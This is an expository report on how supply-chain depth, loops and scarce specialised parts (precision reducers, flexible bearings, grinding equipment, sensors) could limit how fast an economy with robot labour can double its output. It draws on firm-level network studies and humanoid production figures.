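# Supply-chain depth and specialized industrial inputs as limits on how fast a robot economy can grow

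## What a robot or factory depends on, and why this matters for machines that build machines

Supply-chain depth is the number of production stages behind a finished product, and breadth is the number of distinct inputs the product depends on. An industrial robot has a gear in every joint, the gear turns on bearings, the bearings are made of a particular kind of steel, and a grinding machine gives them their final shape. The grinding machine also contains bearings. Together, such links form a dependency graph, a network that connects each product to every input, tool and machine needed to make it.

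Supply chains have become part of a debate about how fast an economy could grow once robots do all the labour, including building more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated that such an economy could double its output about once a year with existing production methods. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure, based on a rougher method. Output can double only if the supply of a very long list of small, specialised inputs keeps up, and the doubt is whether it can. Doubling time, the time a growing stock of robots, machines or output takes to double, equals 0.69 divided by the continuous yearly growth rate, so a rate of 0.35 a year gives a doubling time of about two years.

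Both estimates assume that robots can do the work, which leaves the question of materials, equipment and know-how. Forethought points out that a single robot probably won't copy itself. Instead, the copying would be done by many machines across many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. A single robot joint gives an idea of what that involves.

### One robot joint, traced upstream

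A robot's elbow needs a precision reduction gear because an electric motor turns fast with little force, while the elbow has to turn slowly, with a lot of force, and stop exactly where it should. Small and medium robots usually use strain wave gears, and large ones usually use two-stage reduction gears, according to *Introduction of Technology for Robot Reduction Gear Bearings* (Hayakawa, 2022), which is written from the standpoint of JTEKT, a Japanese maker of bearings and machine tools.

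A strain wave gear has three main parts, according to the website of the manufacturer Harmonic Drive. The motor turns the wave generator, an oval steel disc with a thin ball bearing around it. The disc sits inside a flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside and pushes the cup into an oval, so that its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring, often two fewer. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn, so the gear reduces the speed a hundredfold in one stage.

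The thin ball bearing's inner ring stays bent into an oval, and its outer ring flexes back and forth as the disc turns. According to *Flexible thin-walled bearing life testing machine and data analysis* (2025), the life of the whole gear depends mainly on this bearing. The version Hayakawa describes has rings 0.6 times as thick as those in JTEKT's general-purpose thin bearings and carries 1.5 times the load. Balls fill 75 percent of its track, compared with 50 percent in the general-purpose bearings. A second, stiffer bearing of a different design supports the output shaft.

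Most bearings are made of a steel with about 1 percent carbon and 1.5 percent chromium. According to *Steels for Bearings* (Bhadeshia, 2012), this alloy was adopted for bearings in 1905 and makes up most of the six million tonnes of bearing steel produced worldwide each year. Improvements since 1905 have come largely from making the steel cleaner. Bearings tend to fail when a crack starts below the surface at an inclusion, a speck of foreign matter in the metal, and spreads upward until a flake breaks off, as the University of Cambridge's *Study guide* to bearing steels explains. The flexible bearing in a strain wave gear places even higher demands on the steel. *Research on Ultra-high Rotary Bending Fatigue Strength of Flexible Bearing Steels* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes a steel for this purpose that the Chinese producer Jiangyin Xingcheng makes in an electric arc furnace,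 largely from scrap, with less than four parts per million of oxygen.

The steel reaches the bearing maker soft, because hard steel is difficult to machine. The maker cuts rings from tube, heats them to roughly 840 °C, quenches them in oil or salt, and reheats them gently to make them less brittle. According to the parts distributor MRO Supply's guide to bearings, the rings are then too hard for ordinary cutting tools, so the maker has to finish them by grinding. In JTEKT Machine Systems' *List of Grinders for Machined Parts*, one machine grinds both faces of an outer ring, another then grinds the outside diameter, and an internal grinder finally cuts the track in which the balls run. GlobalSpec's *How are bearing balls made?* describes a separate process for the balls, which includes an acid bath to remove scale, grinding with a fine-grit wheel, and lapping, a very fine final polish.

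A grinding wheel is a mass of hard grains held in a bond of metal, resin or glass. 3M's *Precision Grinding & Finishing Solutions for Bearing Industry* lists wheels with grains of cubic boron nitride, the hardest common abrasive after diamond. Manufacturers make it by squeezing ordinary, soft boron nitride at around 50,000 atmospheres and well above 1,000 °C. This requires a heavy press with a heated cell and tungsten carbide anvils. Shaping tungsten carbide requires diamond wheels, whose grains are made in a similar press. Glass-bonded wheels must then be fired in a kiln.

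The supply chain loops back on itself at the abrasive, and also between grinding machines and the bearings they help make. A JTEKT grinding machine (2023) has an optional wheel spindle that runs on the company's own rolling bearings, and the Swedish bearing maker SKF sells high-precision bearings for the spindles of lathes and grinding machines (SKF's *Engineering Competence*). JTEKT also put a large vertical grinder of its own design to work on its large-bearing production lines, according to *Development of a VGX-100 Super-Large Vertical Grinding Machine* (2012). Steel and bearings form another loop. Bhadeshia credits roller bearings with a central part in the development of the continuous rolling mill, which now makes most of the world's wide steel strip.

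Grinders need bearings that are themselves finished on grinders, but existing grinders can finish the bearings for the next ones. How much a loop like this limits growth depends on how much of a machine's output goes into copies of itself and how long each cycle takes. If a grinder contains a few dozen bearings and finishes several thousand a week, supplying the next grinder takes a small share of its output, although spindle bearings need more accuracy than most. Loops also make supply-chain depth hard to measure, because a count that follows every link never ends, so any figure for depth depends on where the count was stopped.

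### Materials, equipment and upkeep

Purchasing managers sort suppliers into tiers by their distance from the final maker. For the joint above, the gear company is tier one, the bearing company tier two and the steelworks tier three. These tiers track the materials that end up inside the product, so they leave out the equipment used to make its parts, such as the grinder, its wheel and the press used to make the wheel.

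Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a US trade investigation that robots have no standard bill of materials, or parts list, and that data on their supply chains are poor, which makes it nearly impossible to estimate demand for their components (*RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*).

A dependency graph has three kinds of links, and growth affects each differently. Demand for materials that go into the product, such as steel and chromium, rises in proportion to output, so making twice as many bearings takes twice as much steel.

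Demand for the equipment used to make the product rises more sharply. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a more technical treatment of the calculation behind Binder's estimate, puts the usual wear and retirement of equipment at 10 to 20 percent a year. Take a bearing plant that has ten grinders and replaces one each year. To double within a year, it needs ten additional grinders as well as the replacement, so its orders go from one to eleven. The grinder maker may itself need new machines before it can fill those orders. The jump happens only once, and orders then grow at the same pace as everything else, but it comes at the start, when the stock of machine tools is smallest.

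Equipment also needs consumables and know-how to keep running. The consumables include grinding wheels, quenching oil, coolant, acid and lubricant. The quantities are small, but a grinder can't work without wheels. Wheels wear down and lose their shape, and JTEKT Machine Systems sells a grinder that restores a metal-bonded wheel without taking it off the machine.

Know-how is harder to assess. Hayakawa credits "a special heat treatment" with making the outer ring 1.3 times as safe against fatigue, but doesn't explain how to do it. IndustryWeek's *The Robotics Supply Chain Already Has Winners and Losers* claims that money cannot buy the metallurgical secrets needed to rival Nabtesco, a leading Japanese maker of robot gears, because engineers pass them down over decades. The trade magazine gives no measurements to support this. Its claim is also about human firms, so it is weak evidence of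 how long AI engineers with a test laboratory would need to work out the same secrets.

### The fixed-recipe rule

The worry about small inputs rests on a simple rule. Suppose that a product has a fixed recipe, so that each unit takes a set amount of every input and no amount of one can make up for a lack of another. Output then cannot exceed what the scarcest input allows:

output ≤ the smallest of (x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

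where x is the available amount of each input and a is the amount that one unit of output takes. Economists name this form after Wassily Leontief, who developed the accounting of what industries buy from one another in the 1930s. If a robot has 20 strain wave gears and the world's plants make 20,000 flexible bearings a month, the limit is 1,000 robots a month, however much steel and however many motors are on hand.

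The binding input is the one that limits output at a given moment. A cheap part can limit output as much as an expensive one. Once the supply of the binding input expands, output rises until another input binds. How far it rises depends on the other inputs' headroom, which is the multiple by which output can grow before an input's existing capacity runs out. An input with eightfold headroom lasts for three doublings of output.

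The rule is more worrying for products with many inputs. If a product has 1,000 inputs and each independently has a 1 percent chance of running short, then on average ten run short, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. Some inputs are also sole-source, meaning that only one producer or plant makes them to the required specification, so a single fire or bankruptcy can cut off the entire supply. Growth models can miss such cases. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production would be the bottleneck, the author was sceptical but accepted that the model might miss a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

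Inputs do not all carry the same risk. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* rates standard bearings and common electric motors as low-risk because other industries already buy them in volume. It predicts trouble for parts that combine high performance, few suppliers and a lack of standard designs. The flexible bearing seems to fit that description much better than an ordinary ball bearing does.

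### What relaxes the rule

The mix of inputs needed to make a product seldom stays fixed for long. When an input is scarce, stockpiles provide the quickest relief, but they run out. If a plant makes an input at a constant rate while demand, initially equal to output, doubles over a year and keeps growing, a stockpile equal to six months of initial use covers the gap for a little over a year.

Diverting inputs from other users can increase robot production more, if those inputs have other users. Binder expects investors in robots to outbid everyone else for machinery and materials, and idle factories to restart as prices rise. If robot makers used 1 percent of the world's bearing steel and could take the rest from other buyers, robot production could grow a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, before steelworks had to expand. Far fewer flexible bearings could be diverted, since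 few products other than strain wave gears use them.

Substitution works well for some materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of replacing copper with aluminium. An aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are roughly 1.3 times larger and heavier. Bearing steel has been harder to replace. Bhadeshia describes a lower-carbon alloy that performed comparably in accelerated fatigue tests, but the industry kept using the old one. One reason is that low-carbon steel takes longer to soften for machining, so switching would have slowed that step of manufacturing. He presumes that many other modified alloys lack the full set of data needed for industrial use.

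Producing such data is part of qualification, the tests a buyer uses to confirm that a new supplier, plant or material meets its specification. Buyers can instead lower the specification. Liu and colleagues found that their ultra-clean steel had only a slightly longer fatigue life than conventional bearing steel. This suggests that a robot maker in a hurry could use conventional steel, though they tested steel samples and not finished gears.

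Redesign can remove the need for an input. Hayakawa notes that small crossed-roller bearings are difficult to make, so designers of small strain wave gears often support the output shaft with a type of ball bearing instead. JTEKT made that bearing 1.8 times as stiff by leaving out the cage that separates the balls and fitting more of them. Redesign can also break the loop in which grinding machines need bearings and bearings need grinding machines, since JTEKT also offers its grinding machines with spindles that float on a film of fluid instead of rolling bearings.

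Of these remedies, only new capacity can continue for as long as the economy keeps doubling, but it is usually the slowest. Its pace depends on lead time, the time from order to delivery, which includes both the wait in a queue and the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives lead times of weeks for standard machinery, more than a year for some specialised equipment, and one to two years for most factories, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. More robots can shorten the construction work, but they do not shorten the queue for a grinder unless the grinder's maker expands too. If demand doubles every year, a bearing plant that takes two years to build and qualify has to open with room for four times the demand when it was ordered.

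## Counting the inputs: how broad and deep industrial supply networks are

A planner deciding which inputs need new capacity first has no complete list to work from, and the length of such a list would depend on what counts as one input. Customs offices worldwide use the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes divide traded goods into about 5,000 classes. All ball bearings share one class, so the flexible bearing in a robot's elbow has the same code as the bearings in a skateboard.

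Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of its output, are coarser. The most detailed US tables have at most 405 industries, according to *Firm-level production networks* (Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, 2026). A widely used international database has 56. Even at its finest level, the European classification puts bearing makers and gear makers in the same class, so when a gear company buys a bearing, a table built on that classification shows an industry buying from itself.

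Counts of parts run much higher. Strategy for Industry's *Manufacture of parts and accessories for motor vehicles* puts a single car at more than 30,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Such totals can count every identical bolt separately, whereas a list of part numbers counts each design once. The totals leave out the machines that make the parts and the chemicals they consume. Separate registers list individual chemicals, and one trade class can cover a great many of them.

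Another option is to count firms, which Bacilieri and colleagues put at about 200 million worldwide, including six million in the United States. The most useful unit depends on the question. The danger from fires depends on how many plants make an input, since a fire closes a plant. Whether robot makers can divert an input from other users depends on total world output of that input, regardless of how many firms make it.

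### Firms, mapped from tax records

The fullest maps of who supplies whom come from value added tax (VAT) records. When one firm sells to another, the tax office learns who they are and how much tax was due. Dividing the tax by the tax rate gives the value of the sale, and researchers can combine these records to map a whole country's supply network. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024) does this for Hungary, mapping 243,399 firms and 1,104,141 links between them in 2019. The paper also cites networks of 1.1 million firms and 5.5 million links in Japan, and 0.8 million firms and 17.3 million links in Belgium.

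By these figures, the average firm has four or five suppliers in Hungary, five in Japan and 22 in Belgium. Most of the gap probably comes from how each country collects its data. Hungarian firms did not have to report sales that carried less than about €250 in tax, and Diem and colleagues kept only pairs of firms that traded in at least two quarters. One widely used Japanese dataset comes from surveys in which firms name their major customers and suppliers (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024, *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk*). Bacilieri and colleagues found that the average firm has around 40 suppliers in complete data from Ecuador, which has no reporting threshold, and from Hungary after it abolished its own.

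Filtering one-off trades out of the earlier Hungarian network removed almost half the links but only about a tenth of the value of all transactions. This has little effect on estimates of total output, but it makes the network a poor guide to binding inputs, which may be cheap. The filter is also likely to drop equipment purchases. For example, a bearing plant that buys one grinder every few years trades with the grinder's maker too rarely to be included.

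Forty direct suppliers is not many, and Bacilieri and colleagues stress that some firms have a very large number of customers but none has a similarly large number of suppliers. The number of indirect suppliers grows quickly with each tier. If each of 40 suppliers has 40 suppliers of its own, and so on, the third tier alone contains up to 64,000 firms, more than half of a national network of 100,000. *Synthetic supply networks* (Ng, Mungo and colleagues, 2026) puts the average distance between two firms in such networks at about three links, so after a few tiers nearly every firm connects to nearly every other. Many of these connections run through caterers, accountants and office suppliers, so a connection is weak evidence that one firm needs another to keep working.

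Tax records also rarely show what a firm sold, so researchers usually assume that each firm makes only the product that defines its industry. The Hungarian network leaves out imports and exports as well, which is a serious omission for a small, open economy. Adding up the sales does not produce an input-output table either, because, as Ng and colleagues point out, the two kinds of data treat wholesalers, transport costs and finance differently.

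### Products, mapped from trade and by language models

Listing inputs requires data on products as well as firms, and several research groups have tried to infer from trade data which products are used to make others. In *Product-level value chains from firm data*, Fessina, Tacchella and Zaccaria (2025) used the customs records of practically all Italian firms that import or export. They counted one product as an input to another if an unusually large number of firms imported the first and exported the second. Their network has about 5,000 products and 454,000 links, or 91 direct inputs per product on average. If each of those 91 inputs has 91 inputs of its own, the total is about 8,300, which is more than the number of products in the classification, so the lists must overlap heavily.

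O'Clery, Radcliffe-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions*, worked with a billion sales among 20 million firms between 2021 and 2023. A commercial provider had compiled the data from customs, shipping and company records. For every pair among 1,228 products, they calculated

A = (share of firms making product j that buy product i) ÷ (share of all firms that buy product i)

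If 30 percent of bearing makers buy grinding wheels and 3 percent of all firms do, the ratio is 10, and grinding wheels count as an input to bearings. Cardboard boxes have a ratio close to 1 because every kind of firm buys them. A firm counts as a maker of a product only if it sells more of it than the average seller, and a similar test applies to buyers. The main version of the network includes a link only if the ratio is at least 2 and at least two firms buy the input and make the product.

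This method picks up tools and machinery, which hand-drawn maps of single industries tend to leave out. For example, its inputs to tomatoes include wooden stakes, fertiliser and harvesting machines. However, it understates inputs that everyone needs and misses those that firms buy domestically, such as a brewery's water. It also wrongly listed washing machines as a normal input to semiconductors, because semiconductor firms were buying them to strip out the chips during the chip shortage of 2022 and 2023. That link doesn't belong in a map of normal production, but it does show how firms got round a shortage.

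Fetzer, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Production Networks*, used language models instead of transaction data to build AIPNET, a network of over 5,000 products. In a "build" step, several models with specially tuned prompts propose which products are inputs to which others, and in a "prune" step the models re-evaluate every proposed link. The method can cover products for which trade data are poor, but the links reflect what the models have learned about production, not what any firm bought. AIPNET also does not separate direct inputs from indirect ones, as Persenda and Rius (2026) point out in *Mapping hierarchical input networks*. Iron ore, for example, could appear as an input to a bearing in the same way as steel. Persenda and Rius propose a way to recover the tiers after the network is built.

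O'Clery and colleagues compared their network with AIPNET. The correlation between the two sets of links reached about 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between the number of inputs per product reached about 0.68. The two networks therefore agree moderately well on which products have many inputs, but much less well on which inputs each product uses.

Part of this disagreement arises because the transaction network has four times as many links as AIPNET. If links count only as present or absent, two networks that differ that much in size cannot correlate above 0.5, even if the larger one contains every link in the smaller. The gap is widest in food and chemicals, where the transaction network has 5.8 and 4.5 times as many links. The language models may overlook minor chemical inputs, or the transaction method may find too many.

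O'Clery and colleagues found weaker agreement with a third source, the rules of origin in NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement. These rules specify which inputs count when customs officers decide where a product comes from, and the correlation with links drawn from them was only 0.15. The method did better on two supply chains that other researchers had mapped by hand, for electric-vehicle batteries and semiconductors. Products on those lists had far denser links to one another than random sets of products did. This shows that the method recognises groups of related products, which is easier than correctly identifying each product's inputs. Hidalgo's *Mapping Global Value Chains* inferred links among more than 1,200 products from the trade of some 300 regions and also warns of false positives. Figures such as 91 inputs per product are rough because there is no confirmed list to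 check them against, and they depend on the threshold for counting a link.

### Depth in a network with loops

Economists get round the problem of loops, such as the one between grinders and bearings, by giving each link a weight equal to its share of cost. The resulting measure is the output multiplier, which McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, interpret as the average number of production steps behind a good:

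Lᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ Lⱼ

Here Lᵢ is the output multiplier of industry i, and aⱼᵢ is the share of its spending that goes to industry j. An industry's depth is one for its own step plus the average depth of everything it pays for. Payments to households, such as wages, have a depth of zero.

Suppose that every industry spends half of each dollar of sales on inputs from other industries and pays the other half to households. The industry's own work is one step. Half of the dollar goes on to its suppliers for a second step, they pass on a quarter to their own suppliers for a third, and so on:

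1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The average length of supply chains can be calculated even when they contain loops. Some of the money may pass through the same steelworks many times, but the amount is smaller each time. If industries spent 80 percent of each dollar on inputs, the average chain would have five steps.

Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an animal's trophic level, its place in a food web. Plants are at level 1, animals that eat only plants are at level 2, and an animal with a mixed diet usually falls between whole numbers. In an economy, an industry that pays only households is at level 1.

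In a closed economy, the average output multiplier equals gross output, which counts every sale between firms, divided by GDP, which counts only final output. Dividing the table into more industries does not change this ratio, so it would not show a greater average depth. McNerney and colleagues found higher multipliers in China than in the United States, partly because China has more manufacturing and partly because wages make up less of its industries' spending. Farming is an exception. Machines do much of the work on American farms, so American agriculture has a multiplier close to that of manufacturing, while China's more labour-intensive agriculture ranks lower among its industries.

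Replacing workers with robots could therefore lengthen the average chain, since money that once went to wages would go to suppliers. Input-output tables would show only part of this change. They normally record the purchase of a machine as investment rather than as an input, so the measured chain includes a grinder's wheels and coolant but not the grinder.

McNerney and colleagues argue that longer supply chains speed up growth, because improvements add together along a chain. Suppose every industry becomes 1 percent more productive each year. A good made in one step then gets 1 percent cheaper a year. A good made in two steps gets about 2 percent cheaper if its maker buys everything from the first industry, because the maker gains from its supplier's improvement as well as its own. Among 40 countries between 1995 and 2009, the average multiplier had a correlation of 0.53 with growth in output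 per hour worked. Across individual industries, the multiplier explained about 13 percent of the variation in price changes. This evidence gives no reason to assume that longer chains slow growth, but countries with long chains also differ from others in many ways, and the theory concerns better technology, not the time needed to build more factories.

An average weighted by cost also barely reflects the longest chains. In the economy where every industry spends half its money on inputs, only one dollar in 512 reaches a tenth stage. The grinding wheel used in making the robot's elbow, for example, adds very little to the average. Yet under a fixed recipe, a missing input at the tenth stage stops output just as one at the second stage does.

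Product-level maps show somewhat more of the structure because they can weight cheap and expensive inputs equally. Fessina and colleagues found an average trophic level of 2.83 for the products in their Italian network. Levels ranged from 1.00 for coarse animal hair to 4.84 for travelling circuses, with floating platforms second highest at 4.37. Each level is an average over many routes, so some individual chains are longer. The figures are still close to the four to six levels, from raw materials to assembly, that Strategy for Industry gives for cars.

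Products fall only loosely into tiers, however. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly ordered hierarchy, the Italian network scored 0.15, which is more order than chance would produce. Loops weaken the hierarchy, since even the simplest textile fibre takes machinery and packaging to produce. When Fessina and colleagues grouped the products into broad classes, the hierarchy could no longer be distinguished from noise. Coarse data can therefore give a reasonable average depth while losing the order in which products depend on one another.

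### How much depends on a few firms

Breadth and depth don't show how much output would stop if one firm disappeared. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) simulates this for each of 91,595 Hungarian firms. In the model, physical inputs are essential to a manufacturer, so losing half of one halves its output, whereas a shortage of services such as consulting does less damage. The larger a firm's market share, the harder it is to replace. When a firm fails, its customers lose inputs and its suppliers lose sales, and both losses spread until output settles at a new level. The firm's risk score is the share of the country's output lost.

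The score was about 23 percent for 32 firms, while 99.8 percent of firms affected less than 1 percent of output. Size did not reliably predict which firms were among the 32 highest-scoring, as the largest of these was thousands of times bigger than the smallest. They included machinery repair firms and producers of energy, chemicals, electrical equipment, electronics and vehicles.

The failure of any of the 32 firms would cause the same loss, about a quarter of the economy. About two thirds of them form a tight loop of critical suppliers in which the failure of any one stops the rest. The others, many of them small, have the same score because they supply the loop. A small firm's score could fall sharply if its customers had a second source for what it sells.

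The result depends heavily on the fixed-recipe rule. When Diem and colleagues let firms substitute other inputs for any they lacked, the top group disappeared. It grew to 66 firms, each affecting about 42 percent of output, when every input was made essential. The model also assumes that suppliers cut deliveries to all their customers in proportion, without giving priority to the most important buyer, and that firms form no new supply links after a failure.

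The group's membership also changed quickly. Of the 32 firms at the top in 2016, 12 had been replaced by others by 2017. The reason isn't clear from the data, though new suppliers and changes in market share are both possible. Much of the risk seems to have come from who happened to be buying from whom, since so much turnover in one year would be surprising if the top firms owed their position to processes that no one else could master.

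Fessina, Cimini and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ecuador, where the failure of any one of ten firms would cut output by 40 to 50 percent in the same kind of model. They first removed all links worth less than $22,300, which left about 29,000 firms, so the Ecuadorian and Hungarian figures are not directly comparable.

### What an industry average leaves out

Most economic models use tables of industries because data on firms are scarce and confidential. Diem and colleagues tested how much this distorts estimates of losses. For example, two bearing firms might be the same size, with one selling only to robot makers and the other only to carmakers. If the first closes, robot makers lose all their bearings and carmakers lose none. An industry table shows only that bearing output has fallen by half, so the model spreads the loss evenly over both groups.

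Diem and colleagues ran the test on Hungary at the start of the pandemic. They used monthly employment records to estimate how much each firm had cut back between January and May 2020, then simulated how the disruption would spread through the network of 243,399 firms. They repeated the simulation with the firms merged into 86 industries. Finally, they created 1,000 artificial versions of the shock that kept each industry's total loss the same but distributed it differently among firms.

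The industry model gave a loss of 9.6 percent of output every time, because the versions of the shock were identical at the industry level. The firm model gave 11.5 percent for the actual shock and between 10.5 and 15.3 percent for the artificial ones. The industry model underestimated the loss by about 19 percent on average and by 37 percent in the worst case. On average, two firms in the same industry spent only 23.5 percent of their money on inputs from the same industries.

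Errors for individual industries were larger. The industry model underestimated losses by 60 percent in electronics, 54 percent in machinery, 50 percent in metal products and 42 percent in chemicals, the industries that robots and machine tools depend on most. It overestimated losses in some other industries, by up to 150 percent.

The error remains without fixed recipes. When Diem and colleagues allowed full substitution between inputs, losses fell, but the industry model still estimated them at 5.5 percent, compared with at least 9.5 percent in the firm model. A standard economic model with flexible prices produced a similar gap. However, the one-product assumption probably makes firms look more different than they are. The missing imports probably do too, because a firm that buys an input abroad appears not to use it. The test also provides little evidence of how a table with 400 industries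 would perform.

Industry data give better estimates of firms' risk when researchers add some information about the firms themselves. Fessina, Cimini and colleagues used flows between several hundred Ecuadorian industries, together with each firm's total sales and purchases, to generate artificial supply networks. Firms' risk scores in these networks correlated at about 0.8 with their scores in the real network, and the method identified seven of the ten riskiest firms.

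Both Hungarian studies measure short-run shocks, not long-run growth. Customers have little time to replace an input that vanishes in a shock, whereas in a growing economy existing suppliers keep producing and buyers have months or years to look for alternatives. The question for growth is how fast each supplier can expand in that time. Diem and colleagues expect aggregation to distort estimates of growth at least as much as estimates of shocks, but they did not test this, and the estimates could be too high or too low.

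An industry average can hide a firm with no spare capacity, which would make a growth estimate too high. It can also hide alternatives, since Diem and colleagues suggest that if firms in one industry buy such different inputs, there may be several ways to make the same product, and a firm short of one input could copy a competitor's recipe. How often that would work is uncertain, because some of these firms, such as bearing makers and gear makers, buy different inputs to make different products.

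## The parts of a humanoid robot and which would run short first

A parts list that gives world output for each part can show which part of a robot would run short first, which an industry table cannot do. Denain and Rivière (2026) compiled such a list for the research group Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They concluded that precision gears would run short first for humanoids, which are robots with arms, legs and roughly human proportions.

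### Inside the machine

Actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey. Sensors account for another 10 to 20 percent, computers for 10 to 15, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10 each. The parts for one robot currently cost between $30,000 and $150,000. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators, not counting those in its hands. A typical actuator contains a motor, the electronics that drive it, a reduction gear (reducer), several bearings and a position sensor.

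The motor is usually a servo motor, which measures its own position and corrects it. Large makers include Yaskawa and Panasonic in Japan and Bosch and Siemens in Germany, and no single country dominates, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. But the motors contain magnets, and the strongest magnets for their weight are made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. China has about 90 percent of the market for these. If a robot needs 4 kg of magnets, a million robots need only 4,000 tonnes, less than 2 percent of the 250,000 tonnes or more that SemiAnalysis has heard China can produce in a year. The main risk is that China withholds exports, which it began to restrict in 2025.

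Humanoids use three types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, a central gear turns several others that circle it inside a toothed ring. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads, for example in the thighs. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, have a disc with rounded lobes that rolls around inside a ring of pins. Strain wave gears, which have a flexing steel cup, fit into tight spaces such as wrists. Denain and Rivière's reference robot has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, and their figures imply that it also has twelve strain wave gears.

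Nabtesco makes nearly 60 percent of the gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots, by SemiAnalysis's count. Harmonic Drive leads in strain wave gears. Its main Chinese rival, Leaderdrive, has 30 to 40 percent of the Chinese market for these gears, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate in humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*. Apex Dynamics makes planetary reducers.

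Some joints, especially in the legs, use a screw to turn the motor's rotation into a straight push. In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers sit between the screw and its nut and spread the load over many points of contact. SKF and a few Asian firms make these screws. Ball screws, which use balls instead of rollers, carry less load but have many more suppliers, because machine tools need them too.

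Each joint also needs an encoder, the sensor that measures its angle, and many have a torque sensor to measure how hard the joint is twisting. Six-axis force sensors measure pushes and twists in every direction, and a robot with one at each wrist and ankle needs four. ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot are two of the few suppliers. McKinsey expects production of these sensors to scale up slowly because calibrating them takes precise equipment that few firms have enough of.

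Batteries, ordinary bearings and cameras come from much larger industries. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, and China's CATL is the largest producer. If each robot carries two kilowatt-hours, a million robots would use a thousandth of the world's annual output. Bearing makers produce tens of billions of bearings a year. That total doesn't show how many are the flexible bearings used in strain wave gears, but every finished gear contains one, so a count of gears already includes them.

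For computing, most humanoid makers buy a ready-made AI module, usually from Nvidia's Jetson series, and add small control chips at the joints. McKinsey thinks the difficulty is making these work together safely, not a shortage of chips. In ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, Niko Ciminelli, an adviser to SemiAnalysis, says he expects robots to need much more memory than they do now. Denain and Rivière mention chips as a possible limit for drones but not for humanoids.

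### The ceilings

Denain and Rivière apply the fixed-recipe rule to each part, dividing its yearly world output by the number in one robot. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, which is enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough for 500,000 humanoids at four per robot. The table lists how many humanoids a year the current output of each scarcer part could supply, and how much that output would have to grow to supply 10 million.

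| Part | Humanoids a year from current output | Growth needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7-fold |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2,500,000 each | 4-fold |
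| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 2.7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.2-fold |

Planetary reducers and one other part would run short first, at the same level of production, so doubling the output of planetary reducers alone would not allow any more robots of this design. Doubling the output of both parts would raise the limit to a million robots, at which point strain wave gears would also limit production. Torque sensors, encoders and roller screws would be short as well by the time production reached two million, so the shortages would come close together.

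The ceilings assume that robot makers get the world's entire supply of each part. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that other buyers will not disappear, so the practical limits are lower. The assumption is especially strong for cycloidal reducers, because large industrial arms depend on them. If humanoids took them all, factories would get no more of these arms, which already help to build robots. However, Denain and Rivière think their output figures are probably too low for many parts, since manufacturers publish little.

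McKinsey ranks the risks differently, rating cycloidal reducers as easier to scale than strain wave gears, and planetary roller screws as riskier than either. Both rankings could be right, because Denain and Rivière compare how much of each part factories make today, while McKinsey also considers how hard it would be to make more. Planetary and cycloidal reducers could run short first, but their production could then grow quickly, while a shortage of roller screws could last longer.

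### How much headroom is left

Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. Reaching 500,000 a year would require a 31-fold increase, or five doublings. Production had been doubling every six months, and at that pace the increase would take two and a half years.

Makers have already used some of that headroom. They shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the market research firm Counterpoint, cited in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third quarter's pace equals 64,000 a year, which leaves room for about eightfold growth, or three doublings.

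Growth may also have slowed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, an average of about 11,000 a quarter. An increase from that average to 16,000 implies a doubling time of about eight months, although one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. At that pace, the three remaining doublings would take two years.

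Other counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. Doubling these half-year counts gives annual rates from 38,000 to 80,000, which leave headroom of thirteenfold to sixfold. The choice of count therefore changes the headroom by only about one doubling.

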